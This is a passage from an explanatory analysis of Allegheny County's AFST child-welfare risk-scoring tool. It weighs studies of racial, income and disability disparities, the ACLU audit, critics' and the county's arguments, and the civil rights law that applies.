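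Overrides don't always narrow racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in jailing grew after judges received risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. In their 2020 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such difference in Allegheny screeners' willingness to follow the score.

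### Before and after the tool

Before-and-after studies of the racial gap have had different results. The county's commissioned evaluation found that the gap fell from 9 points to 7, according to GroupLens. Stapleton and colleagues found a drop of less than a point. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap stayed at 9 points, with screen-in rates of 68% and 59% before the launch and 62% and 53% after it.

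The largest fall comes from Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, who studied 79,725 discretionary referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They classed a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child and no Black child. Their basic model is

$$y=\beta_0\,\text{Black}+\beta_1\,\text{Post}+\beta_2\,(\text{Black}\times\text{Post})+\text{controls}+\varepsilon,$$

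where $y$ is 1 if staff screen the referral in and Post is 1 after the launch. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the change in the gap. For it to measure the tool's effect, screen-in rates for the two groups would have had to move in parallel if the county had never adopted the tool.

The gap was 10.9 points before the launch and fell by 3.3 points afterward, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Among referrals with the same score and similar recorded details, it fell by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3. It fell most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, by 6.0 points from 9.2.

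The county's default usually sends high-scoring referrals to an investigator. Rittenhouse and colleagues think this left staff less room to treat high-scoring families differently. The tool's launch raised screen-in rates mainly at the top of the scale, and the researchers' figures suggest that it brought in especially white families at high risk of removal. Investigating more white families can narrow the racial gap without reducing the number of Black families investigated.

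Limiting overrides seems to have narrowed the gap in one comparison, but screeners' overrides narrowed it in the other. Both results are possible because part of the gap comes from Black children having higher scores on average, and part comes from staff treating children with the same score differently. Following the score more closely reduces the difference in treatment but makes the difference in scores matter more. A default for the highest scores can therefore reduce the overall gap, even though a strict rule for every score would increase it.

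Rittenhouse and colleagues report further signs that the tool made decisions more even. Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 referrals both before and after the launch, the size of the racial gap varied much less from one screener to another afterward. Before the launch, referrals involving Black children were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and this difference later fell by 1.9 points.

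A change elsewhere in the agency could have caused the fall in removals, so the researchers compared the discretionary referrals with abuse reports, which staff must always investigate. In this comparison, the estimated reduction was 1.7 points, significant only at the 10% level.

### Why the before-and-after results differ

The researchers may disagree partly because they counted referrals differently. In Stapleton and colleagues' data, a referral naming four siblings counts four times, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues count it once. Families with many children therefore have more influence on Stapleton and colleagues' results.

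Rittenhouse and colleagues also had more than six years of referrals from before the launch, while the other studies began in January 2015. The gap was unusually small in the spring of 2016, just before the launch. That quarter has little effect on a six-year average but noticeably lowers a 19-month one, which would make the gap's later narrowing look smaller.

Later data cannot easily explain the larger fall. Rittenhouse and colleagues followed referrals into the years when later versions of the tool were in use, but their yearly estimates show that the overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly returned. The reduction lasted only among the highest-scoring referrals.

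The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In a linear version of De-Arteaga and colleagues' model, the estimated racial gap fell by 3.3 points for correctly scored referrals that did not merit a flag, almost exactly Rittenhouse and colleagues' figure. The estimated fall was 4.5 points larger for referrals that merited one. But the margin of error on the 3.3-point estimate is more than 7 points either way, so the 2022 paper is equally weak evidence that the tool had no effect and that it helped. The raw gap in the same data did not change, which further weakens the case that it helped.

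The case for a modest reduction thus depends mainly on one study, by Rittenhouse and colleagues. The county changed its field-screen rule at the same time as the launch, although they write that, to the best of their knowledge, no other changes to screening coincided with it. The new rule would bias their estimate only if it affected Black and white families differently, which is possible. To produce the pattern they found, it would also need to have affected high-scoring families most.

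Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also have an interest in the study's result. They built the AFST under contract, still work with the county, and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. They disclose all this in the paper. The study has far more extensive data than the others and uses a standard design, so these ties are more a reason to want an independent replication than to dismiss the finding.

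Other assessments are more cautious. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports that the county's commissioned evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes across racial groups. *Better Together* found that access to a score also narrowed the gap in Colorado, but the study included very few Black children. Eiermann's *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* considers it largely uncertain whether results from single jurisdictions apply elsewhere. Rittenhouse and colleagues themselves warn that a tool without Allegheny's default might have a different effect.

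### Does an algorithm-only policy matter if nobody wants one?

The county responded to Cheng and colleagues mainly by providing corrected data and advice on how to process them. When the data were processed as the county advised, the claim about accuracy no longer held, but the main result did. County leaders have said that they never let the tool make decisions by itself, and the department credits the tool with reducing racial disparities.

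The developers object to the comparison itself. Rittenhouse and colleagues call it "purely theoretical" because the AFST was not designed to work without human supervision. They think a county deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to know how it changes the decisions people already make.

The 18-point gap does not show that the tool made screening in Allegheny less equal, and nothing in the before-and-after studies suggests that it did. In 2022, Stapleton told the Associated Press, in a story the Pulitzer Center republished, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families." The corrected rates for Black children support this, at 50.5% before the tool and 50.2% with it.

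The algorithm-only figures can also help a county decide how much freedom staff should have to disagree with the tool. Critics worry that a county short of money might let the tool decide alone. An agency can also take smaller steps in that direction, such as lowering the score at which its default applies or discouraging supervisors from overriding it. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues regard the mandatory flag as a "soft" form of automation. Their comparison indicates the risk of extending such a default to most of the scale, although Rittenhouse and colleagues' results suggest that a default limited to the highest scores can help.

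### Poorer neighbourhoods

De-Arteaga and colleagues repeated their analysis for income, using neighbourhood poverty as a stand-in. They split referrals by whether any child involved came from an area where at least 20% of households were below the poverty line, and compared the two groups.

| Referrals screened in | Poorer neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 66% | 61% | 5 |
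| Screeners with the tool | 58% | 57% | 1 |
| Score alone, same number of investigations | 65% | 54% | 11 |

Here too, the gap in staff's decisions with the tool was much smaller than the score alone would have produced. The gap also shrank after the launch, but the researchers do not attribute this to the tool. They found no clear change in how staff treated the two groups after controlling for allegation type, month and screener. The mix of referrals may have changed instead.

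Screeners may have responded somewhat more strongly to risk in poorer areas. At an assessed score of 5, the odds of an investigation were about 15% lower in poorer neighbourhoods than in others. The odds were about the same at a score of 10 and about a third higher in poorer neighbourhoods at a score of 20. This pattern held before and after the launch, but it did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

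The analysis uses neighbourhood as a rough guide to family income, so it counts a mother on benefits in a prosperous suburb as better off and a well-paid couple in a poor district as poor. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the true income gap could be larger than 1 point.

### What a narrower gap can prove

Baron, Doyle and colleagues, economists who study discrimination in child protection, point out that a difference between racial groups may reflect facts missing from the data as well as discrimination. Equal investigation rates can be just as ambiguous. If children in one group were in danger more often, investigating both groups at the same rate would leave more of that group's children unprotected.

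Ideally, overrides would narrow the gap because staff know more than the score reflects. A screener who learns that a high-scoring father has no contact with the child has a reason to close the referral, whatever the family's race. If Black children more often have high scores based on old or irrelevant records, such decisions will narrow the gap even if no one intends it. Most of the staff who spoke to Cheng and colleagues described their decisions in roughly this way. But screeners who decided by coin toss would also narrow the gap, so we can't confirm what staff said from the rates alone.

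Some screeners said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One described a 15-year-old boy who had not seen a dentist for five years and needed nine root canals and seven fillings. His dentist had not reported him, and the screener believed this was because he was white. To correct for that kind of bias, screeners would have to be less reassured when a white family's file contains little, as well as doubt some calls about Black families.

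Black children were more likely to be investigated than white children with the same score, the opposite of what we would expect if many staff had corrected strongly for race. Some screeners may have made such corrections while others leaned the opposite way. Experience seems to make little difference, as Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that the contrast between senior and junior screeners depended on the child's race. Staff may also be unwilling to talk openly about correcting for race, because anti-discrimination law applies to child-welfare investigations.

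A narrower gap could hide missed harm, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted apparent mistakes in both directions. The table gives their results per 1,000 discretionary referrals.

| Per 1,000 referrals | Black, before → after | White, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child was removed within six months | 30 → 27 | 15 → 12 |
| Investigated, but no child was removed within six months | 428 → 412 | 370 → 356 |
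| Investigated, but no allegation was substantiated | 248 → 202 | 217 → 178 |

Every figure fell, so the tool does not seem to have narrowed the gap by exposing either group to more danger. However, the default made staff close fewer high-risk referrals, which would reduce the number of closed referrals followed by a removal (top row) even if staff had become no better at judging them. Among high-risk referrals, investigations without a removal became more common. These may have been needless visits, or visits that led to help and kept a child at home.

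The researchers also estimated how much of the gap was "unwarranted", using a method from Baron and colleagues. With $T=1$ for a screen-in and $Y(0)$ for whether the child would enter foster care within six months if staff closed the referral, an unwarranted gap is

$$P(T=1\mid \text{Black},\,Y(0)=y)-P(T=1\mid \text{white},\,Y(0)=y).$$

The unwarranted gap is the difference in screen-in rates between Black and white children who would have the same outcome without an investigation, $Y(0)$. The researchers could only calculate a range for this gap because nobody observes $Y(0)$ for investigated families and the county does not assign screeners at random. The range fell from about 9 to 10 percentage points before the tool's launch to about 6 to 7 afterwards. By these estimates, the tool removed some of the unwarranted gap, but most of the racial gap that remains is unwarranted.

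That conclusion assumes that a foster care placement indicates the same level of danger for both groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary of the economists' work reports that in Michigan, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Allegheny's caseworkers and courts also remove Black children more readily, some of the 27 removals per 1,000 in the table reflect that readiness rather than danger that screeners missed. If they do not, staff are closing more than twice as many referrals that soon end in a removal for Black children as for white children. Investigating fewer Black families to equalise the rates could then make this worse.

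## Does the tool itself disadvantage Black, poor or disabled families?

The developers left race out of the score, but a model can treat everyone's records alike and still give two groups different scores. If $f(x)$ is the score for a set of records $x$, the gap between the groups' average scores is

$$\sum_x f(x)\,\big[P(x\mid \text{Black})-P(x\mid \text{not Black})\big].$$

The gap in average scores grows when one group has more of the records that raise scores. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool by researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, found that 27% of referred households with a Black member included someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households. If that record raised a score by two points (an invented figure), it would add 0.36 points to the gap.

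Whether a parent has a record in the county's data depends partly on money. Two mothers may have the same depression, but the data include only the one treated through a public programme. Earlier reports also count towards later scores, even if the caller was wrong. The model predicts placement, which the agency and a court decide, so it can learn patterns in their decisions as well as signs of danger.

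### Eubanks and the county

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, brought these objections to a wide audience in her book *Automating Inequality*. The county published a reply on 31 January 2018, and it still says on its web page about the tool that her account has "numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks (2018) answered in an open letter.

The county objected that Eubanks had portrayed the tool as targeting poor families. She replied that the model has data on families who use public services but not on those who pay for help privately, so poorer families get higher scores and more scrutiny. She quoted Erin Dalton, then head of the county's data office, as telling her, "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton added that the data could still help protect children.

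According to Eubanks, the county's own statement implied that receiving public services raised the score for 55% of families in the first model. If so, it lowered the score or made no difference for the other 45%.

Eubanks's use of overrides as evidence is less convincing. The county had said that staff closed about 30% of the highest-risk referrals, and she called this an unacceptably high error rate. But staff close these referrals without an investigation, so a closure shows only that they disagreed with the default of investigating.

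Eubanks also warned that the score could fulfil its own prediction. A passage quoted in computer scientist Ernest Davis's SIAM News review of her book, *Automating Inequality* (2018), describes a mother whose neighbours see an investigator at her door and become more willing to report her. If she then loses her children, the model's prediction appears correct.

The tool's own effects could not have influenced the weights in its first two versions, because the developers trained those versions on referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed. Those effects could still influence a family's later inputs and make the model look more accurate when someone checks its predictions against what happened.

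Davis shared many of Eubanks's worries but was not convinced that the tool performed worse than any other system. He thought her case studies gave more reason to doubt that the benefits to poor families outweighed harms such as lost privacy and the fear of losing a child.

### What the ACLU audit found

The ACLU's researchers, led by Marissa Gerchick, obtained from the county de-identified records that closely matched the data used to build Version 2. They also had the weights for several versions and three months of data from the working system in early 2021. They mostly analyzed a slightly updated Version 2, which they call V2.1.

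They first examined the effect of giving a household the result of its highest-scoring child. Suppose a caller reports that a five-year-old is being neglected. The five-year-old scores 5, and two siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18. The household falls under the high-risk protocol because of the oldest child, although the call was about the youngest.

Staff must assess every child on a referral, and averaging the children's scores could hide the child in most danger. But using the highest score makes high results much more common. If each child had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores were independent, a household with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one such score. Siblings share many records, so the real increase is smaller.

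When the researchers looked at children individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black children received each score except 1 and 20. Combining the scores widened the racial difference:

| Share of referred households, 2010–2014 data | With a Black member | Others |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | 33% | 20% |
| High-risk protocol, five or more people on the referral | 47% | 30% |
| Someone has ever been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
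| Someone has ever been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has ever been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Household size doesn't explain the difference, because Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children. The researchers, like the county, counted a household as Black if anyone on the referral was recorded as Black.

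The last three rows show what the ACLU calls "ever-in" records. A parent who once spent a night in jail keeps that record even if the charge led to no conviction. Someone who was eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, can have a record without having used the insurance. Version 2 had already dropped some of the benefits records. Nothing a parent does later can remove these records, although a model can offset them with other, more recent information.

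The researchers retrained the model without the disputed records to measure how much those records improved its predictions. The original model had an AUC of 73.9%. Removing either the juvenile probation records or the "ever-in" records lowered it to 73.7%. Removing the behavioural health records, or all three groups together, lowered the AUC by less than one percentage point.

The ACLU concludes that using these records is a policy choice, since accuracy hardly depends on them. That seems right, but removing them would leave most of the racial difference in place. Among referrals with five or more people, the gap in recommended investigations was 17.4 percentage points with the "ever-in" records and 15.6 without them. Other inputs presumably carry much of the same information. The change could still matter a great deal to a family close to the high-risk threshold, and an AUC calculated over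 all children would barely reflect that effect.

The researchers asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when they published. A county spokesman later did not answer reporters' detailed questions about the ACLU's criticism.

### Disability records

V2.1 used three inputs from behavioural health records, which cover mental health and addiction services. One was whether the child reported as a victim had any history in those records, and another was whether the alleged perpetrator did. The third was how long ago a parent had last used these services.

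In its audit, the ACLU found people whose inputs were identical except for the alleged perpetrator's behavioural health history. Those with a history on the referral scored zero to three points higher. Three points can move a household from 15, where staff have no default, to 18, where the default is to investigate. Version 3, in use when the audit came out, also included specific mental and behavioural health diagnoses.

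The county defended its use of disability data, saying that the data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need additional support (Ho and Burke, 2023, *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination*, Associated Press). Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objected that such data measure characteristics people cannot change, instead of how they behave as parents.

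The county's answer is incomplete because the predicted outcome is removal. Youth Today's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, a reprint of a March 2023 Associated Press story, reports LaLiberte's view that there is no evidence disabled parents harm their children at higher rates. It also cites a 2012 federal report noting that parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody as much as 80% of the time. If agencies and courts have been too quick to remove these parents' children, a disability record will predict removal even where it does not predict harm.

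Some behavioural health records are relevant to a child's safety, such as those showing a parent's current addiction. But if an input records only whether a parent has any history, the score counts that parent the same as one who had counselling years ago. A screener can look up the difference, but the score does not reflect it.

### The press reports and the Justice Department

In April 2022, an Associated Press investigation reported that the tool would flag Black children more often than white children. The county called the comparison hypothetical and said several points in the story were inaccurate. The researchers whose work the story described also published corrections.

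The story also reported that parents and their lawyers are not allowed to see the score. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, recalled that when a judge demanded to know a score, the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Dalton, by then director of the county's human services department, feared that giving parents their scores might discourage them from seeking help.

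After the article appeared, several people filed civil rights complaints in the autumn of 2022, according to Ho and Burke. Two anonymous sources said that lawyers in the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had cited the Associated Press investigation and urged them to file formal complaints. The county said in January 2023 that it had not heard from the department. By March, Youth Today was reporting that the department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups.

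One complaint came from Andrew and Lauren Hackney. Lauren has an attention disorder that affects her memory, and Andrew has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke. They took their baby daughter to hospital after she stopped drinking from her bottles, and she was treated for dehydration. Officials later removed her from their care. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* dates the court case to November 2021. The girl was still in foster care in March 2023, when federal lawyers planned to interview the family.

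Because the score is kept secret, the Hackneys do not know what it was or which inputs affected it. They cannot tell whether their disabilities made any difference, which makes a complaint difficult. Their case does not show that the tool caused the removal, because hospital staff may have reported enough to justify an investigation at any score, and neither the investigator nor the judge would have seen the number.

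It is unclear what happened to the inquiry after March 2023. The county has kept using the tool, but that does not mean the department closed the case or cleared the county.

### What counts as discrimination in law

A statistical gap is not by itself illegal. Intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or disability. Disparate impact, which requires no such motive, means that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group and that its user either cannot justify it or could achieve the same purpose with less harm. Federal civil rights law does not treat poverty as a protected trait, so Eubanks's main complaint would have to be recast as a claim about race or disability.

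The audit's results resemble the evidence a disparate-impact claim requires. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families in This Pennsylvania County* argues that other designs might have been less discriminatory with little loss of accuracy. The county could answer that it has a strong reason to identify children in danger, and that removing the "ever-in" records would narrow the gap only slightly.

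The main law on race is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers programmes that receive federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules issued under Title VI, which left federal agencies to enforce them.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. A Black family in Pittsburgh who objected to the difference between 33% and 20% would now be unlikely to get federal help without evidence of intentional discrimination.

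A disability claim has a firmer basis because the Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act are statutes, which an executive order cannot repeal, and individuals can sue under both. How far these laws cover unintended harm is less settled. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court assumed that Section 504 covers some disparate impacts but declined to extend it to all of them. The 2025 order is also broad enough to discourage federal agencies from bringing disability cases based on disparate impact.

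Parents may not need to rely on disparate impact, because a model that adds points for a mental health record uses disability-related information directly. In 2015, the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services told child-welfare agencies to assess disabled parents individually and not to rely on generalisations. The county could reply that the score only helps decide whom to visit and that the investigation is the individual assessment. That is a serious defence, although an unnecessary investigation is a burden.

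### The case for the tool

Screeners already used biased records before the AFST, and dropping the score would not remove those records. Screeners would also still see disability data if the model stopped using it. The developers told reporters that caseworkers commonly consider such factors.

The usual alternative elsewhere is a checklist. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a Californian comparison between a model like the AFST and the Structured Decision Making checklist. Among the 7% of children whom the model ranked as highest risk, 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the checklist rated very high risk. The shares with substantiated allegations were 33.0% and 12.8%.

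This is good evidence that the model predicts the agency's later involvement better than the checklist. It is weaker evidence that the model is fair, because a biased agency's decisions can be easy to predict. The model's developers ran the comparison themselves, and Allegheny had no checklist before the AFST.

The developers have pointed to the model's AUC within each racial group as evidence of fairness. A within-group AUC compares Black children only with one another, and does the same for other children, whereas a hotline ranks everyone together. The ACLU therefore used the cross-AUC, which compares children across groups:

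$$\text{xAUC}(A,B)=P\big(S_{A,\text{removed}}>S_{B,\text{not removed}}\big).$$

The ACLU found significantly worse cross-AUC results for Black people. Cross-AUC measures how well the model ranks children in one group against children in another. For example, a Black child who is later removed from home could score 18 and one who stays home 14, while the corresponding non-Black children score 13 and 9. AUC would be perfect within both groups, but the Black child who stays home would score higher than the non-Black child who is removed. Some such misrankings can occur even with accurate probabilities if removal is more common in one group, so the result alone does not show that the model overstates Black children's risk of removal.

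The county also commissioned an ethical review before launch. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), Allegheny County DHS agreed with Dare and Gambrill that, because the tool was more accurate than current decisions, not using it would raise "significant ethical issues". That argument has force, because refusing to use better information can leave a child in danger.

But the reviewers relied on the developers for their account of the tool, and Dare worked at the same university as one of the developers. *Ethical Analysis* (2019), the county's published version of their review, comments on two papers that the development team wrote in early 2016, before it corrected the first model's AUC downwards. The review's argument from greater accuracy therefore needs checking again against the lower figure. The review also could not have considered the faulty live scores.

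The county has become more open about its methods. It refused Eubanks's request for the model's weights, but the 2019 report on Version 2 by Vaithianathan and colleagues lists the weighted variables in an appendix. Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Independent Reviews* (2020) says that anyone can request the AFST's weights, and the ACLU received them. Researchers can use the weights to audit the model, but access to them doesn't let a parent correct a mistaken jail record, because the parent never learns that the record affected the score.

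### What families and workers said

*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), another study led by Logan Stapleton, gathered the views of 35 people, including parents, lawyers, social workers and non-profit managers, in seven discussion groups. According to the county's summary, their responses were negative overall. Participants feared that predictive models would widen surveillance, reinforce racism and make agencies more punitive. They wanted affected families to have more say, and thought the money would do more good if families received it directly.

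The county considers many of these concerns unjustified, partly because participants did not see evidence that such tools had reduced racial gaps and some comments were about child welfare in general. Those are fair criticisms, and 35 people cannot represent every family the hotline deals with. But evidence about racial gaps does not resolve objections to surveillance, because a parent can reasonably object to the county using her therapy records even if it uses everyone's in the same way.

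The proposal to give families the money spent on the tool also has limits. An ACLU lawyer put the cost of creating and maintaining the tool at more than a million dollars. One million dollars divided among the 11,751 discretionary referrals of 2017 would be about $85 each. That might pay an overdue utility bill, but the county would still need a way to decide which referrals to investigate.

Fear of surveillance may also affect children's safety. Frank said clients had asked whether the system was watching them because they used public assistance or community programmes. Dalton's reason for withholding scores, that parents might stop seeking help, assumes they would react badly if they knew how the tool worked. Withholding scores prevents that reaction only while parents don't know what data the tool uses.

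The county held six community meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that official documents present consultation with agencies and professionals as community participation. The outside groups named in the county's process evaluation include service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but not the parents the tool would score. Parents may have attended the public meetings, but a meeting at which officials explain that the tool uses only existing data gives parents little power to decide whether the tool should use that data.

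Workers had mixed views. Bruce Noel, who oversaw the county's screeners, told the Associated Press that people involved with public systems would score higher than white middle-class families. He said his team had little input into the tool's development and was torn about sharing scores with families. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former agency contractor who had been in foster care, thought even a perfect tool would suffer from imperfect data.

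Such tools may also burden staff. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), a two-year study of another agency, found that caseworkers did extra work to repair problems the agency's algorithms had caused. Those caseworkers had to collect much of the data themselves, whereas the AFST retrieves most of its data automatically, so the extra work in Allegheny is probably different.

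### Can a screener's override put this right?

An override can help when a screener knows something specific about a family, but it is much less suited to correcting a bias that affects thousands of scores. If a behavioural health record raises a household's score from 15 to 18, the screen doesn't show that the record added three points.

Even-handed overrides would also leave much of the difference in place. Suppose 33% of Black households and 20% of others fall under the high-risk default, and staff override it for 39% of each group, roughly the rate at which they closed flagged referrals under the first version. The default would then lead to investigations of about 20% of Black households and 12% of others. To bring the first figure down to 12%, staff would have to override the default for about 63% of the Black households. (Some of these families would have been investigated without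 any default, so these figures don't measure the tool's effect on the overall gap.)

For override rates to differ this much, staff would have to consider race deliberately, which may be unlawful, or find reassuring facts much more often about Black families. Staff would also have more work to do, because they must justify closing a high-risk referral but not accepting the default of screening it in. The low-risk protocol makes closing easier, but mainly for families with so little on record that they get low scores.

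Equal investigation rates would not necessarily settle a legal complaint about the score. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employment case, Black candidates had failed a promotion test more often than white candidates, but the employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the promotion results were not a defense to a claim that the test discriminated. The comparison with the AFST is imperfect because failing the test ended a candidate's chance of promotion, whereas call screeners can still close a referral with a high score.

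The county could correct some of the problem before a screener sees the referral. It could rescore recent referrals without the behavioural health and juvenile probation records and count how many households would lose the high-risk label. If later hospital records showed that children in those households had no more injuries than children in other households without the label, the county would have little reason to keep those inputs.
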